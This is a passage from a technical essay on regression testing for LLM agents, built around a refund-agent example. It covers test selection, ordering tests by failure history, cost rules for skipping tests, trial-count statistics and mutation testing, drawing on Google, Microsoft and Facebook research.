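Running each of the six cases 59 times takes 354 trials, which would cost about $11 at the 3 cents a trial that Bhardwaj paid, or $1,770 at $5 a trial. The team also can't sensibly require every trial to pass, because an agent that failed just 1% of the time in each case would have only a 3% chance of passing all 354.

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. These can come from the bug tracker and the support queue, and Anthropic suggests choosing those that affect users most. A suite this small is meant to detect large effects. With five trials per task, a fault that occurs 5% of the time has a 23% chance of appearing at least once. A team that cares about such a fault has to single it out and run more trials for it.

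Raindrop's complaint that evals turn into a collection of known issues is fair if the team adds a separate test for every complaint. Fifty test conversations about hospital stays would be expensive to run, and the team would learn little from them about how the model handles flu. I would still write a failing test for every harness bug, because one inexpensive test can keep the bug from returning for years. For failures in the model's behaviour, I would write one group of tests for each kind of failure.

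 A new complaint then becomes another variant in an existing group, unless it shows a kind of failure that the team hasn't seen before.

If the refund tool enforces the deadline in code, the shop can avoid most of this expense. Two ordinary tests, with orders 30 and 31 days old, then check the deadline for every conversation a customer could have. The team would still keep the illness cases and use a grader to check the agent's replies for false promises.

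## Selecting the tests a change could affect

The team needs 354 trials to run the six refund cases once, and those cases cover only one rule. A shop with dozens of such rules will want to know which tests it can skip after a small edit. In ordinary software, the well-established method is to record which code each test uses, find which code has changed, and run only the tests that use the changed code.

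Suppose the refund tool has three functions. One counts the days since the purchase, one sends the payment and one writes the receipt. The team has four tests, and its testing software recorded which functions each test called in its last run.

| Test | Counts days | Sends payment | Writes receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a 30-day-old order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reject a 31-day-old order | Yes | No | No |
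| Send the money to the original card | No | Yes | No |
| Show the right amount on the receipt | No | No | Yes |

A programmer who rewrites the receipt function runs the 30-day test and the receipt test, and skips the other two. If she changes how the tool counts days, she runs the 30-day and 31-day tests. The software then updates its record, because the new code may call functions that the old code didn't.

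*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) shows that the same method works for individual statements. Its example is a short program that averages the numbers in a file. The program has three tests: an empty file, a file that should produce an error, and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. In the new version, someone has added a statement to the error handling and accidentally deleted one from the code for valid numbers. The selection algorithm compares both versions from the start and, wherever they diverge, selects the tests that reached that point in the old version. It therefore selects the error test and the 1, 2, 3 test, and skips the empty file. Many other techniques of the time would have left out one of those two tests.

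### What makes a selection safe

A selection is safe if it omits no test in the suite that could reveal a fault in the changed program. Running every test is always safe, so the difficulty is in skipping some of them without losing that guarantee. No procedure can identify exactly the tests that will reveal a fault. Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, get around this by finding a larger set that must contain them, provided three conditions hold:

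- The old version finished every test and gave the correct output.
- The team can tell which tests are obsolete, meaning that they use an input the new version no longer accepts or expect an output that is no longer right.
- When the team tests the new version, everything that might influence the output, apart from the code, is the same as when it tested the old one. Rothermel and Harrold call this controlled regression testing.

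Suppose a test that isn't obsolete fails on the new version. The old version passed it and the right answer hasn't changed, so the two versions must have produced different outputs. Only the code differs between them, so the test must run code that is new or modified, or must have run code that has since gone. With obsolete tests removed, this gives

$$T_{\text{fail}} \subseteq T_{\text{differ}} \subseteq T_{\text{changed}},$$

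where $T_{\text{fail}}$ is the set of tests that fail on the new version, $T_{\text{differ}}$ the tests whose output differs between versions, and $T_{\text{changed}}$ the tests that run changed code. A team that runs all of $T_{\text{changed}}$ will find every failure that the full suite would have found. It will also run some tests that had no chance of failing.

Rothermel and Harrold recognize that the requirement to hold everything else constant is often impractical. If a team moves a program to a computer with less memory, a test can fail without running any changed code. They also list nondeterminism, timing and the external environment as difficulties. They suggest looking for ways to control such factors before giving up on the requirement. Where the factors can't be controlled, they conjecture that tests of changed code are still the better choice when a team can't rerun every test.

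### Selection in practice

Selection saves time only if choosing the tests takes less time than running the ones it skips, so practical tools often keep coarser records. Ekstazi, a 2015 tool for Java programs, records which files each test uses instead of which statements. In its developers' evaluation on 615 versions of 32 open-source projects, it reduced total testing time, including the time spent choosing tests, by 32% on average and by 54% for projects with longer-running suites. Ekstazi selects more tests than finer-grained tools but still finishes sooner.

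*File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET* (Vasic, Parvez and colleagues, 2017) reports similar savings from a version for .NET. The .NET version cut testing time by 44% on average for open-source projects and by 65% for a project at Microsoft. The 65% was in addition to the savings from Microsoft's build system, which already skipped tests when nothing in the modules they depended on had changed.

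Google's Test Automation Platform also works with larger units than statements. *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google's developers keep BUILD files, which list the code that each piece of code and each test depends on. When a change arrives, the platform starts from the modified files and follows these lists backwards to find every test that depends on them, directly or through other code. It counts these tests as "affected". If a test needs the refund tool and the refund tool needs a date library, an edit to the library affects that test, even if the test never calls the edited function.

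Memon and colleagues couldn't use the more precise kind of record because collecting it for every test would have slowed the system too much, and they had no tool that covered all of Google's programming languages. Developers were also submitting about one change per second, so the records would soon have been out of date.

Selecting tests by build dependencies let Google skip many but still left too many to run, since a single change can affect millions of tests. Its testing platform originally tested each change separately, so the workload depended on the number of changes multiplied by the number of tests. Both were growing roughly linearly, so the workload grew quadratically. Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction*, write that the designers had "naively assumed" that this selection would be enough to control demand. The platform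 launched in 2009, and by 2012 Google was running low on machines for it.

Google's solution was to collect changes into batches and run each affected test once per batch, on the latest version. In 2017, the platform started a batch about every 45 minutes at busy times. A batch could contain 4.2 million tests, and Memon and colleagues saw results arrive up to nine hours late. Batching also makes failures harder to trace, because any change in the batch could be the cause. Google now uses other software to find the responsible change and has begun predicting which affected tests are likely to fail, so it can run them more often.

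Dependencies only show which tests could fail, and when most tests share the same code, that may be nearly all of them. Rosenblum and Weyuker found this when they applied a selection tool called TestTube to 31 versions of the KornShell, a Unix command interpreter. The tool selected the entire suite for 80% of the versions. The suite had only 16 tests, and many of them used every component. An agent's tests are more like these than like Google's, since almost all of them use the same prompt and the same model.

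### Which conditions an agent breaks

The refund agent doesn't meet the condition that the old version passed its tests, because it passes the illness task only 95% of the time. The team can instead check whether the pass rate drops, as Bhardwaj proposes. This condition is weaker, but it still gives the team a baseline for the new version.

Finding obsolete tests is mostly as easy as before. If the shop extends its refund period to 45 days, a test that expects the agent to refuse a refund after 41 days is obsolete, and the team can find it by searching the tests by order age. The team also has to check whether the instructions for any language model that grades replies mention the old deadline.

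Test selection is safe only if everything but the code stays constant, which may not hold for agents. Two trials of an unchanged agent can differ, and the model or the environment may have changed between them. A test unrelated to the team's edit can therefore start failing, so safety is no longer guaranteed for the tests the team skipped.

Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Google's build system assumes that building the same version of the code always gives the same result, so it stores results and reuses them to save work. Kondareddy and colleagues report that this assumption is sometimes wrong. The system also stores failures, so when a build fails by chance, rerunning it straight away can return the same stored failure.

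Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, partly restores controlled testing. It records the inputs and outputs each time an agent calls its model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A developer can later replay the run, choosing which steps to execute with new code, and Chronicle supplies the recorded results for the rest. In one of their six example incidents, the amount of a refund came from the order's identification number. The developer replays the model's original request, runs the corrected tool on it and checks that the tool blocks the payment.

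The tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code in all six incidents. But Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together, and used a simulated model. They showed that the method works as designed, but not how many real faults it would catch. As a useful precaution, the replay stops with an error if the new code calls a replayed step more or fewer times than the original run did.

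Replay suits changes to tools and other ordinary code, because the model's recorded requests are still realistic inputs. It helps little after a prompt edit or a model switch, when the team needs to know how the model's replies have changed.

### A tool edit, a prompt edit and a model switch

When the team edits the refund tool, it can trace which tests the edit could affect. It can select the ordinary tests of the tool's code as in the four-test example. For tests of the whole agent, the team can record which tools the agent called in each test and rerun the tests that used the refund tool.

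That record can miss rare calls, though. Suppose the agent normally refuses a late refund without calling the refund tool, but in the illness test it makes the wrong decision and calls the tool in 5% of trials. If the team bases its record on ten trials, there is a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) that the record shows no call. The team would then skip the illness test after an edit to the tool's deadline check, even though that check matters most when the agent makes this mistake. Keeping the calls from every past trial reduces the risk. Selecting every test in which the agent is allowed to call the tool would remove the risk, but an agent with one set of tools is allowed to call them in all its tests, so this would select every test.

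The model's input also includes a short description of what each tool does and when to use it. Changing that description can affect conversations in which the agent has never called the tool, so the team should treat the change as a prompt edit.

No trace shows which tests a prompt edit could affect. Rothermel and Harrold describe a similar case in ordinary code, where someone adds a check at the start of an averaging program. Every test runs the new check, so their algorithm selects every test. An edit to the system prompt has the same effect, because the model reads the prompt before every conversation. Switching models also means selecting every test, and the team knows even less about what changed, because it can't compare two models line by line as it can two versions of a prompt.

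Even when every test is selected, some results may stay the same. *CASPER* measures how far the effects of a change spread. It tests Mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent, on 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a manually checked part of SWE-bench. It divides the issues into 52 or 60 groups of related tasks and counts the groups in which the agent failed more often after a change.

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Groups that got worse |
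|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for giving commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
| Switch from Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Switch from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |

The edit to the submission instructions renamed the command for handing in finished work and told the agent to complete all its reading, editing and testing first. Afterwards the agent solved 253 issues instead of 282, and more than half of the groups got worse. A developer who had selected only the tests about submitting work would probably have missed most of the decline. The other three changes improved the total, but each still made some groups worse.

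These counts probably overstate the damage. A group counts as worse if even one more task fails, and the groups contain fewer than ten tasks on average, so some may have got worse by chance. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, but Chawla and Koul point out that this only reduces the variation. Even so, the evidence gives a team no reason to assume that a prompt edit affects only the behaviour it describes.

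### Running fewer tests after a prompt edit

A team could ask a language model which tests an edit might affect. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that coding agents already do this with ordinary tests. One of them, Agentless, notes which tests pass before it changes the code, asks a model which of those are related to the change, and rejects a patch that makes any of them fail. The survey calls this method unsound because the model may choose an irrelevant test, which leads Agentless to reject a good patch, or leave out the test that would have exposed a bad one. Dependency analysis could replace the model's guess for code, although the survey warns that the available methods for Python aren't safe either. No such analysis exists for prompts. A model's guess may help a team decide which tests to run first, but it doesn't justify skipping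 the rest.

*CASPER* relies on sampling instead. After a change, it runs a few tasks from each group and compares the results and the agent's logs with those from the old version. It then ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse, and the team runs the top ones in full. This ranking beat a random order, the only alternative tested. The method needs to learn from records of earlier changes and their effects, which a new team won't have. It also works best for large drops in performance. If a change introduces a fault that occurs 5% of the time, three trials have only a 14% chance of showing it.

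Another approach is to divide the agent into several smaller ones, each with its own prompt and tools. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, extract a map of such a system from its code. The map lists the agents, the tools that each may or may not use, and the handoffs between them. One example is a customer-service system in which the first agent directs requests, the second answers common questions and the third changes seat bookings. From its map, Kahani and Bagherzadeh derive 13 things to test:

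- A request can reach each of the three agents.
- Two agents can each use the one tool they are allowed.
- Each of the four handoffs works.
- The system blocks each of the four combinations of agent and tool that it forbids.

They use the map to plant faults, but a team could also use it to select tests. If someone removes the handoff to the agent that answers common questions, the team can compare the old and new maps to find the missing link, then run the tests for that handoff and for everything the agent does after it.

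However, the list of things to test stays the same when someone deletes an agent's instructions or a tool starts returning errors. Kahani and Bagherzadeh find such faults only by running the system. Comparing maps therefore helps with changes to permissions and handoffs, but a team can't use it to predict what a reworded prompt will do.

Dividing the agent limits where a prompt edit can have an effect. If the team rewrites the instructions for the agent that answers common questions, a conversation that never reaches that agent should be unaffected. The map can't identify those conversations, because the first agent could send any request there. Logs from past trials can, but like the record of tool calls, they can miss rare behavior. If the first agent sends a booking request to the wrong agent 1 time in 20, a few trials probably won't show it. Handoffs also add new ways to fail, so I wouldn't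 divide a small refund agent just to reduce testing.

Moving a rule from the prompt into code is a more reliable way to reduce the number of tests that later changes could affect. If the refund tool enforces the deadline, the programmer can change it from 30 days to 45 and select the tests for that tool. If the deadline is only in the prompt, the programmer has to select every test the agent has. The prompt will probably mention the deadline even if the tool enforces it, so the team will still need to test what the agent tells customers.

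For the prompt edits and model switches that remain, the safest choice is to run every test but keep the suite small. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends this, with a compact set of cases that represent the main tasks and past failures. The team can also vary the number of trials. For 50 tasks, running 59 trials of each means 2,950 trials, which would cost about $89 at 3 cents a trial or $14,750 at $5. Five trials of each would cost $7.50 or $1,250. A team with an expensive agent could run five trials of each task after every edit to look for large drops in the pass rate, and run 59 only for releases and for the few tasks, such as late refunds, where a 5% failure rate is too high.

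## Ordering and skipping tests by their record of failure

A team that has to run every test can still choose the order, so that it finds out early if an edit has broken the refund rule. If the agent is expensive to run, the team can then stop and save the cost of the remaining trials. Large software companies also use past results to decide which tests to skip.

### Scoring an order

Researchers usually score an order of tests by its APFD, or average percentage of faults detected. For a suite of $n$ tests that reveals $m$ faults,

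$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{TF_1 + TF_2 + \dots + TF_m}{nm} + \frac{1}{2n},$$

where $TF_i$ is the position of the first test that reveals fault $i$. The large fraction is the average share of the suite that has to run before a fault shows up, so earlier detection gives a higher score. The last term is a small correction. With it, a random order scores 0.5 on average if only one test reveals each fault.

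Suppose the refund tool has five tests and two faults. If the first test reveals one fault and the third reveals the other, the APFD is $1 - 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.7$. If the team had put those two tests last, at positions 4 and 5, they would still have revealed both faults, but the APFD would be $1 - 9/10 + 1/10 = 0.2$.

The formula treats all tests as equally long and all faults as equally serious. To use it, a team must also know which fault caused each failure. Memon and colleagues didn't have that information at Google, where a single "test target" can contain many separate test cases. Instead, they counted the targets whose result changed between passing and failing.

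With an agent, the team has to order trials as well as tasks. The fault in the illness task shows up in only 1 trial out of 20, so running that task first doesn't guarantee that the team sees the fault first. Suppose the team plans 59 trials of each of 50 tasks, and one task has a fault, but the team doesn't know which. It could finish all 59 trials of one task before starting the next, or run one trial of every task and then go round again.

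If a fault makes the agent fail every time, cycling through the tasks one trial at a time finds it within 50 trials, while finishing all 59 trials of each task before starting the next could take 2,892. For a fault that occurs 5% of the time and shows up within the task's 59 trials, cycling takes about 825 trials on average and finishing each task first takes about 1,460. A team that doesn't know which task is at risk should therefore cycle through them.

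### What past results predict

Most tests in a large suite hardly ever fail. Memon and colleagues studied 5.56 million test targets over one month in 2016. About 91% passed at least once and never failed. After the researchers removed flaky targets, only 68,466, or 1.23%, had revealed a real breakage or a fix. This percentage is described as a share of test executions in the paper's introduction, but it is a share of targets in the paper's table.

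The researchers then looked for signs that a test was about to fail. Targets more than ten dependency steps away from the changed code almost never revealed a breakage. In a simulation, running only the targets within ten steps saved 42% of the resources and missed no breakages. Frequently changed files were more likely to be involved in breakages, as were files that three or more people had edited within a short time. The researchers decided against rerunning the tests that had failed recently, because most of those would have been flaky.

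*Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that Facebook trained on a large set of past test results to make such predictions. For each new change, the program estimates how likely each test that depends on the changed code is to fail, and Facebook runs those most likely to fail. According to a post on Facebook's engineering blog, also titled *Predictive test selection*, dependencies alone would have selected as many as a quarter of all tests for each change to the company's mobile code.

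The program runs about a third of the tests that selection by dependency would run, which halved machine costs. It still catches over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change can break several tests, and any one of those failures exposes it.

Google's newer system works on code that developers have already merged. About every 20 minutes, it takes a recent version, ranks the affected targets by how likely they are to have just broken, and runs the highest-ranked ones. Kondareddy and colleagues evaluated it on three months of data. With 25% of the targets, it found 85% of the faulty changes, and the median time to detect one fell from 107 minutes to 37. The production model doesn't yet have some of the information the evaluated model used, so it may do slightly worse.

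Running a random 25% of the targets caught 56% of the faulty changes, probably because about half of the faulty changes broke more than one target, and a quarter broke at least ten. A random quarter of the targets has a 94% chance of including at least one of ten broken targets ($1 - 0.75^{10}$), but only a 25% chance of including a single broken one.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. The edit to the submission instructions in *CASPER* made the agent worse in 28 of 52 groups of tasks. Running a random quarter of the tasks would probably have revealed such a widespread decline, but it would miss a fault confined to one task three times out of four.

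### When skipping costs less than running

Microsoft researchers turned the decision to skip a test into a comparison of costs. Herzig, Greiler and colleagues (2015), in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality*, call their method THEO. It skips a test when running it should cost more than leaving it out:

$$C_{\text{run}} = C_{\text{machine}} + P_{\text{false}} \times C_{\text{inspect}}$$

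$$C_{\text{skip}} = P_{\text{defect}} \times C_{\text{delay}} \times T \times E$$

The probability $P_{\text{false}}$ is the share of the test's past runs that raised a false alarm, and $P_{\text{defect}}$ is the share that found a real defect. $C_{\text{inspect}}$ is the cost of an engineer investigating a failure. If the team skips the test and misses a defect, the defect stays hidden for $T$ hours and affects $E$ more engineers, at a cost of $C_{\text{delay}}$ per engineer per hour.

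Microsoft's figures were $0.03 for a minute of machine time, $9.60 for an inspection and $4.20 for each engineer-hour of delay. For example, a ten-minute test that has raised 4 false alarms and found 7 defects in 100 runs would cost $0.30 plus 0.04 × $9.60, or about $0.68, to run. If a missed defect would hold up ten engineers for eight hours, skipping the test would cost 0.07 × $4.20 × 8 × 10, or $23.52, so THEO would run it. If the test had never found a defect, the formula would put the cost of skipping it at zero, and THEO would skip it.

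A short clean record can be misleading, so each test has to run 50 times before THEO may skip it. Even after 50 runs without a defect, a test could still be one that finds a defect in nearly 6% of its runs. The main protection is a second rule that every test must run at least once on every code change before release. In Windows, where code passes through several branches on its way to the main version, THEO may skip a test on one branch only if the same test will run on a later one. Office has a single branch, so each test runs at least every third day.

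Herzig and colleagues simulated THEO on the records of more than 37 million test runs from Windows, Office and Dynamics, Microsoft's business software.

| Product | Test runs skipped | Defects caught later | Estimated net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 40.6% | 0.2% | $1.6 million |
| Office | 34.9% | 8.7% | $0.1 million |
| Dynamics | 50.4% | 13.4% | $2.0 million |

Nearly all the savings in Windows came from reduced machine time, whereas in Dynamics they came from engineers no longer having to inspect false alarms, with only about $20,000 from machine time. The simulation couldn't show how developers would have changed their behaviour if some defects had surfaced later.

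Facebook and Google also run the skipped tests later. Facebook tests every change exhaustively before it goes into production. Google runs full test cycles alongside the quick ones, so the next full cycle can still catch the 15% of faulty changes that the quick runs miss. In these systems, a wrong prediction delays finding a regression. A team that uses predictions to skip tests but doesn't run those tests later could release the regression to its customers.

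### The cost rule for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's team has edited its prompt 40 times in the past year. The illness task revealed a real regression after 2 of those edits and raised a false alarm after 4, so $P_{\text{defect}}$ is 0.05 and $P_{\text{false}}$ is 0.1. Investigating a false alarm costs $40 in staff time.

The cost of a missed regression depends on when the team finds it. If a full run catches it before release, the team spends an extra $180 working out which of several edits caused it. If it reaches customers, the agent makes five wrongful refunds of $80 a week for eight weeks, which comes to $3,200. All these figures are invented, and they give the following expected costs for one edit:

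| Choice after a prompt edit | At 3 cents a trial | At $5 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Run 59 trials now | $5.77 | $299 |
| Skip now, run before release | $9 | $9 |
| Skip and release | $160 | $160 |

The second row leaves out the cost of the later run, as THEO does, because that run will happen anyway. The team should test after every edit if trials are cheap, but at $5 a trial it should test edits in a batch before release.

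The last row is more worrying. At $5 a trial, the rule would let the team release the edit without running the illness task, because the expected cost of skipping it, $160, is less than $299. But the $160 is based on just two regressions in 40 edits. The true share of edits that cause a regression could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%, which puts the expected cost of skipping between about $20 and $540. Since that range includes values above and below $299, a team in this position should run the task before release.

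The rule does even worse with a task that has never failed. Suppose a task checks that the agent doesn't give one customer's address to another. If the agent has passed it after all 40 edits, $P_{\text{defect}}$ is zero and the rule skips it, however serious a leak would be. Yet 40 passes are compatible with up to 7% of edits causing a leak.

Herzig and colleagues left severity out of their formula because they couldn't predict how bad a future defect would be. An agent's team can often predict this because it wrote each task to protect something specific. The team can set a minimum value for $P_{\text{defect}}$ and include the cost of a leak, or exempt the most serious tasks from skipping.

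### Short and unreliable records

Newly broken targets are rare at Google, with figures in Kondareddy and colleagues' paper ranging from about 1 in 16,000 results to 1 in a million. But Google tests so much code that three months of data still contained about 20,000 faulty changes. A team that edits its agent's prompt every working day makes about 65 edits in the same period. If 1 in 20 causes a regression, the team has about three examples, far too few to train a program like Google's.

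Waiting for a longer record may not help, because old results lose their value. Google's predictions were best with three weeks of training data and got worse with four or five. THEO keeps a separate record for each setting, such as a type of processor or a branch of the code, and starts the 50 runs again for each new one. Switching an agent to another model is at least as big a change. With 50 tasks, starting again would take 2,500 trials, which would cost $75 at 3 cents per trial or $12,500 at $5 per trial.

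The record also includes chance failures. If the refund agent fails the illness task 5% of the time and the team runs five trials after each edit, the team will see at least one failure after about 15 of 65 edits, even if none of them changed how the agent handles illness. A program trained on this record would learn to predict a failure on the illness task after almost any edit.

Ordinary software has a version of this problem. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of 1,065 test failures in JabRef, an open-source reference manager, were flaky. When Facebook collects training data, it retries failed tests many times to separate failures that repeat from those that don't.

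That filter would be a mistake for the refund agent. A retry of the illness task passes 95% of the time, so the filter would discard nearly all the evidence of the fault the team wants to fix. The team should record passes and trials for each version, such as 56 out of 59, and look for drops in the pass rate between versions.

Another problem is that these programs learn largely from which code changed. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) treats each change as a document and the names of the modified files as its words. If the whole system prompt is in one file, every prompt edit produces the same one-word document. The distance that Memon and colleagues measured doesn't help either, because the prompt is equally close to every task.

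Jungwirth and colleagues offer a way to order tests when there is no record of failures. Developers often edit a test and the code it checks in the same change, so a program can be trained on the version history to match tests with code. On three large projects, at BMW, Teamscale and GitLab, this method reached an APFD of 0.88, nearly as good as training on past failures. It doesn't use test results, so flaky tests can't distort the order.

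Their program had thousands of changes to learn from. An agent's team could keep a simpler record by hand, noting which tasks it added or revised with each paragraph of the prompt. If the team then edited the paragraph about illness, it would run the six refund cases first. This is a sensible way to order tasks, but the *CASPER* results are a good reason not to skip the others.

### What a full check costs

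If skipping tests is risky, the price of running them all matters more. Bhardwaj estimates that one regression check costs $25,000 to $75,000, assuming 50 scenarios, 100 trials of each and $5 to $15 a trial. Elsewhere in the same report, he says a trial may cost between 1 cent and $1, which would put the same 5,000 trials at between $50 and $5,000. A team should measure the price of its own trials before deciding that it can't afford a full run.

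The number of trials depends on how small a drop the team wants to detect. If the old version's pass rate is $p_0$ and the new version's is $p_1$, a standard approximation for the number of trials is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2,$$

where 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to Bhardwaj's 5% risk of a false alarm and 10% risk of missing a real drop. For a fall from 90% to 80%, this gives 101 trials, close to his 100 per scenario. For a fall from 90% to 85%, it gives 362.

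The formula assumes the team knows the old pass rate exactly. A team that has to measure both versions needs more than 200 trials of each to detect the fall from 90% to 80%. It can reuse the old version's results for the next comparison, but only if the hosted model and the environment haven't changed.

False alarms also add up. If each of Bhardwaj's 50 scenarios has a 5% risk of a false alarm, an unchanged agent would set off an average of 2.5 per check, with a 92% chance of at least one. Reducing the risk for the whole check to about 5% requires a limit of 0.1% per scenario, which roughly doubles the number of trials, to 207 per scenario. Otherwise people have to investigate the false alarms, which cost far more than the machines did in Microsoft's simulation of Dynamics.

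Stopping a scenario's trials early is a safer way to save money than skipping scenarios, because every scenario still runs and the team doesn't have to guess which ones matter. Bhardwaj uses a sequential test, which checks results as they arrive and ends a scenario once the evidence is strong enough either way. He reports that this cut the number of trials by 78% in his experiments, although he puts the saving at about half in his introduction. A 78% cut would reduce the 5,000 trials to 1,100, which would cost between $5,500 and $16,500 at his higher prices.

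### Choosing a smaller set of tasks

Some researchers look for a small set of test inputs that can stand in for a large one. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, compares 12 ways of choosing 200 inputs from a larger set with simple random sampling. It combines each of the 12 with seven signals that might predict a wrong answer. It covers 17 models and repeats each experiment 30 times.

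The study treats estimating a model's accuracy and finding its failures early as separate goals. A set of the hardest inputs is good for finding failures, but its pass rate will be lower than the full suite's unless the team corrects for how it chose the inputs. A regression check has a third goal, measuring the difference between two versions. The hardest tasks are poor for this because an agent that always fails a task can't get worse at it. The study scores one model at a time, so it doesn't show whether a set chosen for one version of an agent would catch regressions in the next. The sampling in *CASPER* is closer to what an agent's team needs because it compares results before and after a change.

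A team could also look for tasks that duplicate one another. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* describes FastLane, a system that groups tests that often fail together and runs one from each group. The refund team might find that the agent always gets better or worse at the same time on two tasks, the customer with flu and the customer with a sick child, and run only one of them when testing routine edits.

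With few versions, though, tasks can seem to match by luck. If 50 unrelated tasks each get better or worse at random after every edit, about 38 of the 1,225 possible pairs will move together on all of the first five edits.

A random sample needs no record of past failures. The team could run its most serious tasks after every edit, along with a new random quarter of the rest. Over ten edits, each of those remaining tasks would have a 94% chance of running at least once. A small fault in a task outside the sample could still go unnoticed for several edits, so the team would have to run the whole suite before each release.

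## Checking a test suite with deliberate faults

Running the whole suite before a release doesn't help much if a broken agent would also pass the tests. Mutation testing checks for this by breaking the software on purpose. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on all of them. A test that fails on a mutant has "killed" it. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the team may have found a fault that its tests would miss.

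Suppose the refund tool pays the smaller of the amount the customer requests and the amount she originally paid. If the requested amount is less than the original payment, the code pays the requested amount. Otherwise, it pays the original amount. This example is adapted from *Lecture 2*, notes for a software engineering course, which includes three mutants of the same few lines.

| Version | Asks for $10, paid $20 | Asks for $20, paid $10 |
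|---|---|---|
| Original | $10 | $10 |
| "Less than" becomes "greater than" | $20 | $20 |
| No comparison, always pays the second amount | $20 | $10 |
| "Less than" becomes "less than or equal to" | $10 | $10 |

A test with the amounts in the first column kills two of the mutants. A test with the amounts in the second column kills only one, because the mutant with no comparison happens to pay the right amount. A programmer who had written only the second test would see that a mutant had survived and realise she had never tested a request for less than the customer paid.

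No test can kill the last mutant. It treats two amounts differently from the original only when they are equal, and then it makes no difference which one the tool pays. Such a mutant is "equivalent" to the original, and testers leave it out of the mutation score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

The first test scores 2 out of 2 and the second scores 1 out of 2. In a real program, the denominator is hard to know because no program can identify every equivalent mutant, so people have to look for them by hand (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018, *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*).

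Mutation testing is stricter than measuring which lines the tests execute. A test that called the refund code with both pairs of amounts but never checked the result would execute every line and kill none of these mutants.

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward introduced the method in 1978. They relied on two assumptions to explain why such small faults might be enough. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so a typical bug is a small departure from a correct program. The second, the "coupling effect", is that tests good enough to catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. For example, a programmer might count the refund period from delivery instead of purchase and also round it to whole weeks. A team needs tests with orders 30 and 31 days old to kill a mutant that shifts the limit by one day, and those tests would probably catch this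 combined bug too, even though nobody would plant it.

### Whether mutants resemble real bugs

Researchers can test both assumptions against real faults. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants made by automatic rules were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. The study covered only one C program with 38 faults, according to Papadakis and colleagues.

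Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. They separated each bug fix from any other edits the developer made at the same time. Then they checked whether the developer's test suite killed more mutants with the test that exposes the bug than without it. If it did, a developer who had tried to kill those additional mutants earlier would have had a reason to write a similar test, and might have found the bug.

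This happened for 73% of the faults. Some of the added tests also executed lines that no earlier test had reached, so a simple coverage tool could have pointed to the same gap. But 258 of the 480 added tests executed no new lines, and 153 of those (59%) still killed more mutants. The tests killed only about two extra mutants each on average, which would barely change a score based on thousands of mutants, so a team that wants to find the gap has to look at individual surviving mutants.

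For the other 95 faults, the new test killed no more mutants than the old suite did. Just and colleagues looked at each one and judged that 25 needed stronger versions of the existing rules for making mutants and 7 needed new rules. In one case, a programmer had searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and the existing rules didn't swap one search function for the other. For the remaining 63, or about 18% of all the faults, they couldn't think of a suitable rule.

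They also found that automatically generated suites with higher mutation scores detected more real faults. Papadakis and colleagues objected that this comparison did not account for suite size. A suite of 200 tests will usually kill more mutants and find more bugs than a suite of 20, so mutation scores and bug detection can rise together even if killing mutants has little to do with finding bugs.

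They tested this on nine C and Java programs, including the five that Just and colleagues had used. Among suites of different sizes, the correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one). Among suites of the same size, it fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

The same data give a better reason to use mutants. For each suite size, the researchers compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores against all suites of that size. For faults where the improvement was statistically significant, the top suites were 11 percentage points more likely to detect the fault in the Java programs and 46 points more likely in the C programs. The researchers found no significant improvement for 93 of 231 Java faults and 9 of 68 C faults.

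The explanation seems to be that very few mutants matter for any particular bug. For half of the faults, at least one mutant failed nearly the same tests as the real bug. But only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like the fault, and the rest mostly added noise to the score. A surviving mutant is therefore a useful hint about where to add a test, but you can't tell from a mutation score of 80% how many real bugs the suite would catch. Coverage has the same limitation. *Who Verifies the Builder?*, a 2026 paper on checking software that agents have written, cites Inozemtseva and Holmes's finding that coverage isn't strongly correlated with a suite's effectiveness once suite size is held constant.

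### Fewer and better mutants at Google and Meta

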